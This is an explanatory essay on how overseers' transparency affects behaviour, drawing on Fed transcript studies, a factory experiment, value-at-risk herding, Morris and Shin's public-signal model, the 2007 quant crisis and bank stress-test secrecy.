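Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, compared what members said at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, before and after the discovery, and found that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman. They studied speech because votes hide most of the disagreement. Reading the transcripts for the same years, Meade (2005) found that voting members objected aloud to the proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, while only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Publication did not create this habit of voting together. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990, when members thought nobody outside would read them. EMPCT's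 summary of that work, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), describes widespread disagreement behind a united front and attributes the unity to the chair's power.

In a simple before-and-after comparison, a change in the economy can also look like an effect of publication. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The researchers followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 over the eight years around the discovery, and used a topic model, a program that sorts text into themes, to measure what each person talked about. They also separated the part of the meeting where members present prepared views on the economy from the later part where they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest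 rates.

The table gives the extra change after 1993 for a member with 20 years less experience at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

| | Prepared views on the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Similarity of topics to the rest of the committee | −1% to −7% | up, but clearly on only one measure of three |
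| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, which Hansen and colleagues call discipline. They brought more data, and their prepared remarks covered topics that others had left out. But newcomers also showed what the researchers call conformity in the discussion of interest rates, where they had to react to Greenspan. They spoke up less often there, asked half as many questions relative to veterans as the earlier average would suggest, and kept closer to the group.

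The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on participation. The 3.5% result relies on an estimate of dissent based on the topics members discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of dissent instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The 3.5% result also lost significance when they sorted the text into 70 topics rather than 40.

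To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how well one member's topics predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. His topics at the next meeting followed theirs more closely by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. They conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, but don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Influence is an indirect measure, since colleagues can take up a topic that turns out not to matter.

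A newer study suggests that some of the lost disagreement was not worth keeping. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) analysed 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After 1993, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among the Fed's governors in Washington and about 4 among the presidents of its regional banks. The researchers fitted a model to estimate how much of this was conformity for the sake of reputation, and found that such conformity rose among governors and fell among presidents. More important, members held back their own leanings toward high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. On balance, transparency made correct recommendations more likely, because gains in recessions outweighed losses in booms.

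In all these studies, the new audience was the outside world. Greenspan and the other members had always heard one another. Congress and future employers might count as overseers of a kind, but they would read the transcripts only after five years. The results are therefore direct evidence of how people behave when outsiders will judge them, but only indirect evidence of what happens when a supervisor gets a fuller view.

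### Curtains in a factory

In a 2012 study, *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein tested what happens when managers see less. Managers at a large mobile-phone factory in China could watch every production line across an open floor. Observers whom Bernstein placed among the workers found that many had worked out faster methods but hid them by switching back to the official method when a manager came near, because explaining an improvement took time and could get them into trouble.

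Bernstein then had curtains hung around four of 32 lines. Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15% relative to the others over the following months. The factory still counted what each line produced, so managers could see the results of the workers' actions but not the actions themselves. Prat recommends this arrangement when observing an action would distort it. The agents in his account distort their actions to look able, whereas these workers mainly wanted to avoid an argument about the rules.

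Four lines is a small sample, and besides blocking the managers' view, the curtains cut distractions and hid the lines from one another. Still, the experiment comes closer than the Fed studies to the case of an overseer with direct power over the people it watches. It suggests that being fully visible to managers can make workers stick to one standard method and hide the variations that would have improved it.

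### From acting alike to failing together

In theory, conformity can make people wrong together. For example, ten of Prat's analysts might study the same firm, each with an independent signal and each judged separately by the employer. If the employer sees only results, all ten follow their own signals, and they are all wrong about one firm in 2,000. If the employer also sees the predictions and all ten always predict failure, they are all wrong about half of firms.

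In the earlier example of ten firms, each firm became safer while the group became more fragile. Here the individual analysts get worse too, with errors rising from 37.5% to 50%, so an employer who tallied them would notice. The Fed results look more like the ten firms. Better-prepared members should make fewer mistakes, but if they are also slower to contradict the chair, the remaining mistakes are more likely to be shared by the whole committee.

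Nobody has shown that this happened. Meade and Stasavage measured dissent, Hansen and colleagues measured speech, and Bernstein measured output. Iaryczower and colleagues come closest, because they estimate how often recommendations were correct. But they infer whether rates should have been higher or lower from economic forecasts and from the way members' recommendations moved together, so if nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, they could easily count those recommendations as correct. A better test would judge each recommendation by what later happened to inflation and unemployment, then compare how many meetings had almost everyone wrong before and after 1993.

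More variety would not necessarily help, either. When Iaryczower and colleagues simulated a committee whose regions had more varied economic conditions, transparency produced less conformity but more policy errors, because presidents responded to local conditions that were a poor guide to the country as a whole. In a factory, a worker hidden behind a curtain can invent a dangerous shortcut as easily as a useful one. None of these studies tests the last of the four conditions for fragility, that the common choice hides a shock the overseer has missed.

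## How can a shared measure or signal make everyone fail together?

People who act alike fail together only if their shared choice goes wrong. In financial markets, acting alike can itself cause the failure, as when banks with the same risk models all sell into a falling market. A public signal, such as a central bank's forecast, can also lead people to act alike, because they give it extra weight when they expect others to follow it.

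### Ten firms with one risk limit

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a bank has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. When daily price changes follow a normal distribution, the formula is

VaR = 2.33 × volatility × position,

where volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes, which banks estimate from past prices. A supervisor can require a bank to keep its VaR within its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Real rules add a safety margin, but they share the feature that matters here: when markets become more volatile, a bank needs more capital or a smaller position.

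When policymakers from the G7 group of rich countries were calling for risk management that responded more closely to markets, stricter standards and more transparency, Persaud (2000), in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, warned of a short-run danger. He thought these reforms would probably help in the long run, as market participants got better at telling sound investments from unsound ones. But in the short run, when investors herd, as they often do, the same reforms could increase volatility and spread a crisis from one market to another. Institutional Investor's *mass in motion* explains how this might start: a small rise in an asset's volatility sets off the internal alarms of a few banks with large holdings, and they begin to sell.

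In an invented example, ten firms each have capital of 10 and must keep their VaR within it. At a volatility of 2%, each can hold 10 / (2.33 × 0.02), or about 215. Volatility then rises to 3%, which cuts the limit to about 143, so a firm at the old limit has to sell about 72. If every 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, one firm selling alone lowers it by about 0.7%, and all ten selling together lower it by about 7%.

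If only one of the firms holds this asset, its sale lowers the price by 0.7%, and the firm loses about 1.3. With less capital, it has to sell a little more, but it soon stops selling, with capital of 8.4 and a position of about 120. If all ten firms hold the asset, they sell about 715 in total, and the price falls by about 7%. Each firm loses nearly 13, which is more than its capital. The table shows the cases in between, after the firms have finished selling.

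| Firms holding the asset | Capital left to each firm, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | none |

Every firm obeyed the rule, and each firm's calculation would have been about right if it had been the only seller. But the firms treated volatility as a property of the asset itself, when much of the risk came from who else owned it.

The example leaves out buyers. In a real market, investors not bound by the rule may buy when the price drops. If they bought enough to cut the effect of each sale to a quarter, ten firms would fare about as well as two or three do in the table. The rule is therefore most dangerous when it covers most of the investors who would otherwise buy.

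### Risk that comes from inside the system

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish between shocks that come from outside a system and shocks that the system generates or amplifies itself. They call the second kind endogenous risk and argue that it does the most damage in financial markets. They think trading is closer to poker than to roulette, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. Standard risk models treat a trader like a roulette player, whose bets can't affect where the ball lands.

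Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each pedestrian pushes slightly sideways with every step, and when people walk independently these pushes mostly cancel out. But when the bridge moves, everyone shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as engineers added people, up to 156, but grew sharply when they added ten more. The ten firms have a similar threshold, between four and five holders.

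In the stock market crash of October 1987, the common reaction came from portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting losses by selling shares as they fall. Funds worth about $100 billion, some 3% of the market, used it. Under their formulas, they should have sold about $12 billion in the three trading days before the crash, but they managed only about $4 billion, which left a large backlog of selling for the Monday morning of the crash.

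By 1998, many banks and funds had copied the trades of Long-Term Capital Management, a successful American hedge fund. When some began to close their positions, prices moved against everyone else who held the same ones. Lenders demanded more collateral, which forced further sales. That October, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, as investors who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets rushed to sell them.

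These cases support the idea of a feedback loop, but they are weak evidence against supervisors, because nobody required funds to buy portfolio insurance or copy a rival, and private lenders, not supervisors, demanded the collateral.

British life insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks, and in 2002 the regulator weakened it so that insurers would not have to sell shares into a falling market. The authorities evidently thought that their rule could make the fall worse, though we can't know how much the insurers would have sold.

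Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without a VaR limit to try to isolate the limit's effect. In the simulation, the limit lowered average prices, raised volatility and made the market less liquid, meaning that it was harder to trade without moving the price. These effects were strongest in crises.

Other models give more mixed results. Zigrand and Danielsson, in *What happens when you regulate risk?*, also found higher volatility and bigger price falls, but found that the rules made one form of systemic crisis less likely. In Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, the rules could raise or lower share volatility. So a VaR limit can destabilise a market, but the theory does not show that it always will.

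### Why the safest portfolio can be the worst one

Firms can also fail together without any forced sales. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies how banks should spread their money across assets. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by diversifying, but if every bank diversifies in the same way, they all hold the same portfolio and fail in the same years.

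Two banks and two assets are enough to show this. Suppose that each asset loses between 0% and 10% of its value in a year, with every loss in that range equally likely, and that the two losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 9%. (The numbers are invented, and no sane person would invest in either asset, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

| How the banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
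|---|---|---|
| Each puts everything in a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Each puts two-thirds in a different asset and a third in the other | 2.25% | 1.5% |
| Both put half in each asset | 2% | 2% |

A bank that cares only about itself would choose the last row, as would a supervisor who examines one bank at a time, but that row has the highest chance that both banks fail. If each bank leans toward a different asset, each becomes only slightly less safe, and the chance that both fail drops by a quarter.

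With these numbers, a supervisor should prefer the middle row to the last if both banks failing together costs more than three times as much as one failing alone. Complete specialisation makes sense only if a joint failure costs more than 33 times as much. Beale and colleagues therefore recommend that banks diversify differently from one another, rather than diversify less.

A fuller view would help this supervisor. Each bank's 2% risk figure is correct, and nobody is manipulating it, but the figures would be the same whether the banks fail in the same years or in different ones. To tell which, the supervisor has to see and compare both portfolios.

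### A signal that everyone can see

Overseers also affect what people do by publishing information, such as forecasts or test results. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) found that this can do harm even when the information is honest and everyone interprets it correctly, if people care about matching one another as well as about being right. A trader is in this position when a share is worth buying only if others will soon want it too.

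In their model, each person i chooses an action dᵢ and wants it to be close both to the truth, θ, and to everyone else's actions. The payoff is

−(1 − r)(dᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L).

Lᵢ is the average squared distance between person i's action and everyone else's, and L is the average of Lᵢ across the population. The number r, between 0 and 1, sets how much people care about coordinating. One person's gain from predicting what others will do is another's loss, so the second term sums to zero across the population, and society benefits only when actions are close to the truth.

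The best action is then a mixture of two expectations:

dᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[D],

where D is the average action and Eᵢ is what person i expects.

Everyone sees the same public signal, y, and each person also sees a private signal, xᵢ. Both equal the truth plus a random error. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of that error. The public signal has precision a and the private signals have precision b, so person i's best estimate of the truth is

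Eᵢ[θ] = (ay + bxᵢ)/(a + b).

To predict the crowd, suppose that everyone puts weight k on their private signal and 1 − k on the public one. In a large population the private errors cancel out, so the average action is D = kθ + (1 − k)y. Putting this into the formula for the best action gives

dᵢ = (1 − r + rk)Eᵢ[θ] + r(1 − k)y.

The weight on xᵢ here is (1 − r + rk) × b/(a + b). In equilibrium this has to equal k, since person i is one of the crowd. Solving for k gives

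weight on the private signal = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r)),

weight on the public signal = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

People therefore treat their private information as if its precision were b(1 − r) instead of b. They know exactly how precise the public signal is, but they overuse it because it is the best guide to what others will do. Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium.

The average squared error that results is

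(a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))².

Differentiating this with respect to a shows when a more precise public signal makes the average error larger. It happens only if r is above 1/2 and

b/a > 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)).

The right-hand side is smallest when r is 3/4, where it equals 8. Private information must therefore be more than eight times as precise as the public signal, so the typical private error must be at most about a third as large as the public one.

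When r = 3/4, private precision is 16 and public precision is 1, someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of about 6%, but in equilibrium people give it 20%. The average squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.0625 without the public signal. Doubling the public precision to 2 raises the error to 0.083. The error falls below 0.0625 only when the public precision exceeds 8.

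Morris and Shin concluded that when the private sector is already well informed, officials should publish more only if they are confident their information is very precise. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile.

Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports transparency because public information does harm only under very special conditions. Svensson added that even under the conservative assumption that public and private information are equally precise, society is better off with the public signal than without it. The formula for the error confirms this, since a public signal is better than none whenever a is greater than (2r − 1)b, which always holds when a equals b because r is below 1. A central bank whose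 forecast is as good as a typical trader's should therefore publish it.

Morris and Shin replied with Hui Tong, but the answer that matters most for fragility is already in their original paper. There, they consider an authority that cares about the average action instead of each person's error. In a large group, individual errors cancel out in the average, leaving only the error in the public signal. Such an authority would want people to put little weight on that signal, so their overreaction to it does more harm.

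In Svensson's own benchmark, with r again at 3/4 and both signals at a precision of 16, publishing the public signal cuts each person's average squared error from 0.0625 to 0.0425. But 0.04 of the remaining error comes from the public signal, and everyone shares it. Suppose that people fail when they miss the truth by more than 0.5. Publishing then lowers each person's failure rate from 4.6% to 1.5%. Without the public signal, however, people fail independently, so more than half of a large population would practically never fail at once. With it, this happens in about 1.2% of cases.

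Svensson is right about the average error, but the public signal can still make the system more fragile. The calculation does exaggerate how accurate traders would be as a group without the signal, because it assumes that their private errors are independent. Real traders read many of the same newspapers, so they would share some errors even without it.

The result also depends on people wanting to match one another. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found that this motive makes people more sensitive to public information and the whole economy more volatile. Morris and Shin find that people overreact to their private information instead when they gain from being different, as when firms choose how much to produce for a market their rivals might oversupply.

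### The quant funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered their worst losses ever. They held some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so moves in the overall market should have had little effect on them. American shares rose on the first two days of heavy losses. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs, whose funds were among those hit, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be practically impossible.

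Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. They assumed a fund using it held $8 of positions for every dollar of investors' money, counting both the shares it owned and those it bet against.

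| August 2007 | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% |

Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps because they needed cash to cover losses on mortgage investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. The other funds then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses. The rebound on Friday suggests that nothing had happened to the companies. In a 2011 follow-up using transaction data, Khandani and Lo date the start of the main sell-off to Monday morning and find that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began pulling back on Wednesday.

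The funds had become alike without any supervisor seeing their positions or applying a common rule to them. As more money went into the strategy, competition reduced its profits. Before costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007. A fund that held $2 of positions for each dollar invested in 1998 would have needed almost $9 by 2007 to earn the same return. Many managers also built their portfolios with optimisation software from the same few vendors, which could give them the same exposures. In August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was in trouble, the simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress.

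Hidden positions probably made things worse. Khandani and Lo say one likely cause was that investors generally didn't know how crowded the strategy had become. They expected any repeat in the near future to be milder, because investors had learned more about the sector's size. Similarly, when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, each of its lenders learned how much the firm had borrowed from the others.

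Khandani and Lo call their account tentative, and it is based on one simple strategy, without inside information. They can't tell whether the first sales were forced or a few managers decided to take less risk.

### What seeing does and what the rule does

The lenders to these funds were overseers of a kind, since they could watch the value of their collateral and withdraw credit when it fell. A fund's survival could depend on how often they checked. Suppose a lender demands its money back if a fund's value drops by 20%. If the lender checks the simulated fund every day, it acts on Thursday and forces a sale just before the rebound. If it checks only at the end of the week, it sees a loss of 2% to 6%, depending on how the fund manages its positions, and does nothing.

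Here a fuller view makes forced sales more likely, even though the rule stays the same. Khandani and Lo raise this possibility when they compare shares, which are priced continuously, with contracts that a fund might value only once a month. But they also think the visible prices of shares helped the market recover within days. They suspect that if the funds had held assets that were hard to value, the losses would have been larger and the recovery much slower.

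The British insurers are the opposite case. When the authorities relaxed the test, they stopped requiring a response that could have pushed prices down further, but they could still see how exposed the insurers were.

Waiving a rule doesn't remove the danger, however. If the supervisor let the ten firms keep their positions of 215 when volatility rose to 3%, each would have about a 6% chance of losing all its capital the next day, up from 1%. Since they hold the same asset, they would all lose their capital on the same day. That is much better than certain failure, but too risky to continue for long. Firms that expect a waiver also have less reason to be careful beforehand.

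A better rule would limit holdings before the crisis. If the supervisor had based the limit on a volatility of 3% from the start, the firms would have held 143 each and had nothing to sell when volatility reached 3%. But they would also have held a third less in calm times, and a rise to 4% would still have started the same sales.

The supervisor needs to see all the firms' positions at once to know how strict the limit should be. One firm's VaR report doesn't show whether one firm or ten will be selling. If the supervisor could add up the positions, it would find that the firms hold 2,150 of the same asset, and it could work out that a rise in volatility to 3% would make them sell about 715. It could then ask for more capital against positions that many firms share, or make the limits tighten at different times. In this example, seeing the positions does no harm until the supervisor or a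 lender attaches the same automatic response to all of them.

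## Should a supervisor reveal the model behind its test?

If a supervisor reveals how it will judge an asset, banks have less reason to use their own judgement, but if it doesn't, they may avoid good investments for fear of failing the test. For years, US supervisors described their stress-test models only broadly, and banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still get a costly surprise. Before the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised its plan to make the test more transparent, economists had worked out how disclosure and secrecy might each affect banks.

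### A bank that knows more than its supervisor

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) study a bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the supervisor has only a model's noisy estimate. The safe asset always passes the test. The risky one passes if the estimate reaches a pass mark that the bank knows in advance. A bank that fails has to swap the risky asset for the safe one and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

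The bank wants to hold the risky asset no matter what the asset would be worth in a crisis, because it ignores the harm its losses would do to others. The supervisor wants the bank to hold the asset only if it would be worth enough in a crisis. Like the agent in Prat's model, the bank knows something its overseer needs to know, but it wants to take risks rather than appear competent.

If u is the bank's gain from holding the risky asset, c the cost of failing and p the chance of passing, the bank invests when

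p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0.

If the supervisor reveals the estimate beforehand, or publishes the model so that the bank can calculate it, p is either 1 or 0. The bank then invests whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows that the asset would collapse in a crisis. This is gaming, and it wastes the bank's knowledge, which is better than the supervisor's.

If the estimate stays secret, the bank has to judge p from what it knows about the asset. A bank with a bad asset expects a bad estimate and doesn't invest. But a bank with a decent asset may not invest either, because it can't be sure the estimate will reflect the asset's quality. Secrecy therefore reduces gaming but risks underinvestment.

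An invented example shows the trade-off. Thirty banks are each considering a risky loan portfolio. Ten of the portfolios are weak, ten are sound and ten are strong. Society loses 5 for each weak portfolio that a bank ends up holding, and gains 2 for each sound one and 3 for each strong one. The supervisor's model gives each portfolio one of three scores, with these probabilities:

| Portfolio | Low | Middle | High |
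|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Sound | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Strong | 10% | 20% | 70% |

A bank that invests gains 1 if it passes and loses 1 if it fails. If it doesn't know its score, it therefore invests only if it has at least an even chance of passing.

Suppose only a high score passes. If the supervisor publishes the model, every bank with a high score invests, which on average means one weak portfolio, four sound ones and seven strong ones. Society gains −5 + 8 + 21 = 24. If the model is secret, banks with sound portfolios have only a 40% chance of passing, so only those with strong ones invest. Seven of them pass, and society gains only 21, because secrecy keeps out the four sound portfolios as well as the weak one.

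### Making the test easier

The supervisor can fix this by letting middle scores pass as well. If the model stays secret, a sound portfolio then has an 80% chance of passing while a weak one still has only a 30% chance, so only banks with sound portfolios invest.

| Society's gain | Model published | Model secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test (only high scores pass) | 24 | 21 |
| Easy test (middle scores pass too) | 28 | 43 |

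Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full disclosure in their model if the supervisor can set the pass mark freely. The supervisor can lower the mark until banks with useful assets are willing to invest, while the remaining risk of failing the test still deters many of the others. If it could also choose the penalty for failing, it could achieve an almost ideal outcome by keeping its model secret, making the penalty enormous and passing nearly every bank. Real supervisors don't have that much control over the penalty.

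The proof depends on tailoring the pass mark to the bank. Suppose the thirty banks are split into two halves with the same mix of portfolios. Banks in the first half lose nothing by failing the test, and banks in the second won't accept any risk of failing it. Under secrecy, the first half always invest, but the second half invest only if the test passes everyone. A single pass mark can then achieve at most 14, half of what the supervisor would get by publishing the model with the easy test. Publication works equally well on both halves, because a bank that knows it will pass has no risk of failing. If banks differ enough, and the supervisor's model is accurate enough, publishing is better than secrecy.

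Leitner and Williams find that a common view, that a supervisor must raise capital requirements if it publishes its model, is only partly right. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued in 2017 that if the Fed published its models, it would have to raise minimum capital materially to offset the gaming. But when failing the test does a bank little harm, a supervisor that keeps its model secret already needs a very high pass mark to restrain the bank, and the best pass mark after publication can be lower.

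### Revealing only part of the answer

A supervisor can also reveal only part of what it knows. Under a cutoff rule, it tells the bank only whether the estimate is above or below a certain level. If that level is above the pass mark, a bank told that the estimate is above the level knows that it will pass. A bank told that the estimate is below the level might still pass, but its chances are lower than if the supervisor had revealed nothing.

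In the example, suppose failing the test costs a bank only a third of what it gains by passing. A bank then invests if it has at least a 25% chance of passing. The easy test no longer deters any bank, because even weak portfolios pass it 30% of the time, so society gains 28 with or without secrecy. The hard test deters banks from investing in weak portfolios, but it also fails many good ones, and society gains 29.

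Now the supervisor keeps the easy test and tells a bank in advance if its score is high. Without a high score, weak portfolios have only a 22% chance of passing, so their banks don't invest. Sound and strong portfolios without a high score have a 67% chance, so their banks do. One weak portfolio still gets in with a high score, but society gains 38. A finer scale of scores would narrow the gap by letting the supervisor make the easy test slightly harder. But a harder test always fails some useful investments, and when banks don't much mind failing, it can be better to combine a moderate pass mark with some disclosure.

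In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) write that some disclosure may be best, for example, when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. In the second case, society can tolerate the gaming that follows a favourable message.

A cutoff is the best rule if each message has to cover an unbroken range of estimates. Without that restriction, the supervisor can sometimes do better by pairing very low estimates with very high ones under one message, fairly low ones with fairly high ones under another, and so on. Leitner and Williams call this rule single-peaked because the message that calls for the most caution goes to estimates near the pass mark. A bank told that its estimate is "very high or very low" has to rely on what it knows about the asset. In the example, a bank told that its score was either low or high would have a 12.5% chance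 of passing if its portfolio was weak and a 67% chance if it was sound. The rule can't beat the cutoff with only three scores, because every bank with a middle score would know that it had passed.

Partial disclosure also requires the supervisor to keep its word. After seeing a high estimate, it would rather say nothing so that the bank stays cautious. If banks expect it to break its promise, the realistic choice is between full secrecy and full disclosure.

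### Gaming without convergence

In this theory, publication does harm because a bank buys an asset it knows to be bad. This can happen with a single bank, and nothing in the theory makes banks alike. When the supervisor in the example publishes the easy test, three banks end up with weak portfolios, but those portfolios may fail in different years. The banks would fail together only if the supervisor's model underestimated the same risk at all of them, which the theory doesn't require.

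Secrecy could lead banks to hold the same assets too. In the model, timid banks all retreat to the safe asset, which does no harm because that asset really is safe. If a supervisor were wrong about its safety, secrecy would have led all the timid banks to hold a risky asset.

Leitner and Williams discuss convergence in a remark about the rules the Fed adopted in 2019, under which it showed how its models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. They suggest that banks might copy these portfolios, because they can predict the results, and neglect investments more specific to them. The argument is plausible, but they don't work it out formally. If they are right, a supervisor could cause convergence without publishing its full model, just by giving banks a few examples that were safe to imitate.

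Leitner and Williams also consider whether publication would lead banks to stop developing their own risk models, the "model monoculture" that Barr fears. If learning an asset's true value costs money, a bank in their framework pays for it only when the supervisor keeps its own estimate secret. But secrecy might not improve risk management, because a bank could find it cheaper to build a model that predicts the test. Publication would then at least save the bank that expense.

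Whether a supervisor should reveal its model also depends on how accurate the model is. In one calculation, Leitner and Williams fixed the pass mark and replaced the supervisor's estimate with a random number in a growing share of cases. Secrecy was better when that share was between 7% and 66%, and publication was better otherwise. A supervisor with a very accurate model hardly needs the bank's knowledge. If the model is very inaccurate, keeping it secret makes passing depend so much on luck that banks give up good investments.

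### A sound bank that fails the test

Rhee and Dogra trace convergence to a different problem, which is that a supervisor can mistake a sound bank for a risky one. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), an early draft, assumes that one of two kinds of crisis may occur and that the supervisor understands only the first. "Good" banks choose projects that would pay off in the first kind, "diversifying" banks choose projects that would pay off in the second, and "bad" banks choose projects that never pay off. The supervisor's test identifies the good banks but can't distinguish diversifying banks from bad ones.

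All the banks need to borrow from investors, who can't tell them apart. If the supervisor publishes the results, investors lend to good banks on better terms and are suspicious of the rest. A diversifying bank looks like a bad one and gets worse terms, so banks that expect publication have a reason to choose the good project instead.

The draft's formulas show how large the shift can be. Suppose both crises are equally likely, a bank must borrow 0.2 to complete a project that pays 1 if it succeeds, and there are as many bad banks as sound ones. If the sound banks split evenly between the two projects and the supervisor publishes nothing, each has an expected profit of 0.6. Publication raises this to 0.8 for those with the good project and lowers it to 0.4 for those with the diversifying one. If sound banks know this in advance, they will switch to the good project until the profits are equal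 again, which happens when 62.5% of them hold it.

Unlike the traders in Morris and Shin's model, the banks in this one don't want to imitate one another. They have a reason to be different, since investors value a project that pays off when most others fail. Publication weakens that reason, because investors can't distinguish an unusual bank from a bad one.

Revealing the model can lead banks to choose the same portfolio, which makes them more likely to fail together. For example, if two portfolios each fail in 10% of years, independently of each other, two banks that hold different ones fail together in 1% of years. If the supervisor's test favours one portfolio and both banks choose it, they fail together in 10% of years, even though neither bank has become riskier on its own or deceived anyone.

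### Why the supervisor should sometimes stay silent

Once banks have chosen their projects, publishing the results can't make the banks more alike. It can only help investors avoid bad banks, so in the model it is never worse than withholding the results and often better. Suppose there are five bad banks for every sound one, with the other numbers as before and the sound banks split evenly. Without the results, investors are so wary that every bank, including the bad ones, has an 83% chance of getting a loan. With the results, all the good banks get loans, and the chance for the rest falls to 45%. Some diversifying banks lose out, but investors waste much less money on bad ones.

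A supervisor who decides after the fact will therefore always be willing to publish. Banks foresee this and crowd into the good project, which leaves the economy exposed to the second kind of crisis. The supervisor would do better to commit, before banks choose, to staying silent in some circumstances.

Rhee and Dogra find that a supervisor should publish its model when bad banks are very common or very rare, and withhold it in between. When bad banks are common, steering money away from them brings the largest benefit. When they are rare, a bank that doesn't test as good is almost certainly a diversifying one, so publication helps it. In between, publication does little to improve lending but still discourages banks from diversifying.

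The case for keeping the model secret is stronger if failing banks have to sell assets to repay depositors, because a bank choosing its project ignores how its sales would hurt other banks. Dogra and Rhee find that the supervisor should then publish its model less often.

The draft also shows that a less accurate test is sometimes the better choice. If the test passes some bad banks, the group that fails contains fewer of them, and investors treat that group less harshly. After the fact, the supervisor would always prefer the more accurate test. But if it commits beforehand to using the less accurate one when bad banks are rare, more banks will choose to diversify.

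Silence may be harder to maintain in practice. In the model, investors already know how many bad banks there are, so they learn nothing from the supervisor's silence. Real investors don't know, so if a supervisor stopped publishing its results, they might suspect trouble and panic.

### What would overturn each result

Leitner and Williams vary the overseer's transparency. In Dogra and Rhee's model, banks always know which project the test favours, but how much outsiders learn about the banks from the supervisor varies. This is close to mutual transparency, except that the outsiders are investors.

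Neither theory tests what happens when the supervisor knows more about the banks, but a fuller view would help in Dogra and Rhee's theory. If the supervisor could tell diversifying banks from bad ones, publishing its results would no longer punish banks for being different. Keeping the model secret might also help, because banks can't crowd into a favoured project if they don't know which one it is. However, they would probably work it out from a few years of published results.

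The case for secrecy would fail if supervisors couldn't adjust the test to suit the banks, or if banks knew no more about their assets than the supervisor did. It would also weaken if secrecy led banks to distort their reports. Zhao (2023) studies banks that can manipulate their reports to get a favourable assessment, and finds that supervisors should disclose their models when the way they assess banks is more likely to encourage manipulation. The most useful evidence would show whether banks gave up good investments under a secret test, and whether they took them up again when the supervisor made the test easier.

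Dogra and Rhee's result depends on the supervisor making the same mistake about every bank that chooses the diversifying project. If its errors were random across banks, no project would protect a bank from them, and banks would gain nothing by choosing the same project. The result would also fail if investors could recognise a diversifying bank themselves.

The growing similarity that Bräuning and Fillat found among large American banks fits the theory, but other mechanisms could produce it. They attribute the change to banks cutting back on loans that cause larger losses in the stress test. Capital requirements could lead banks to do this even if investors never saw the results. Corona, Nan and Zhang (2019), in *The Coordination Role of Stress Tests in Bank Risk-Taking*, describe another mechanism. If the government may rescue banks when several fail at once, published results help banks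 coordinate their risk-taking, even if the test makes no mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare banks that face the same test and capital rules but differ in whether the supervisor publishes their results.

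## What happened when stress-test models were published?

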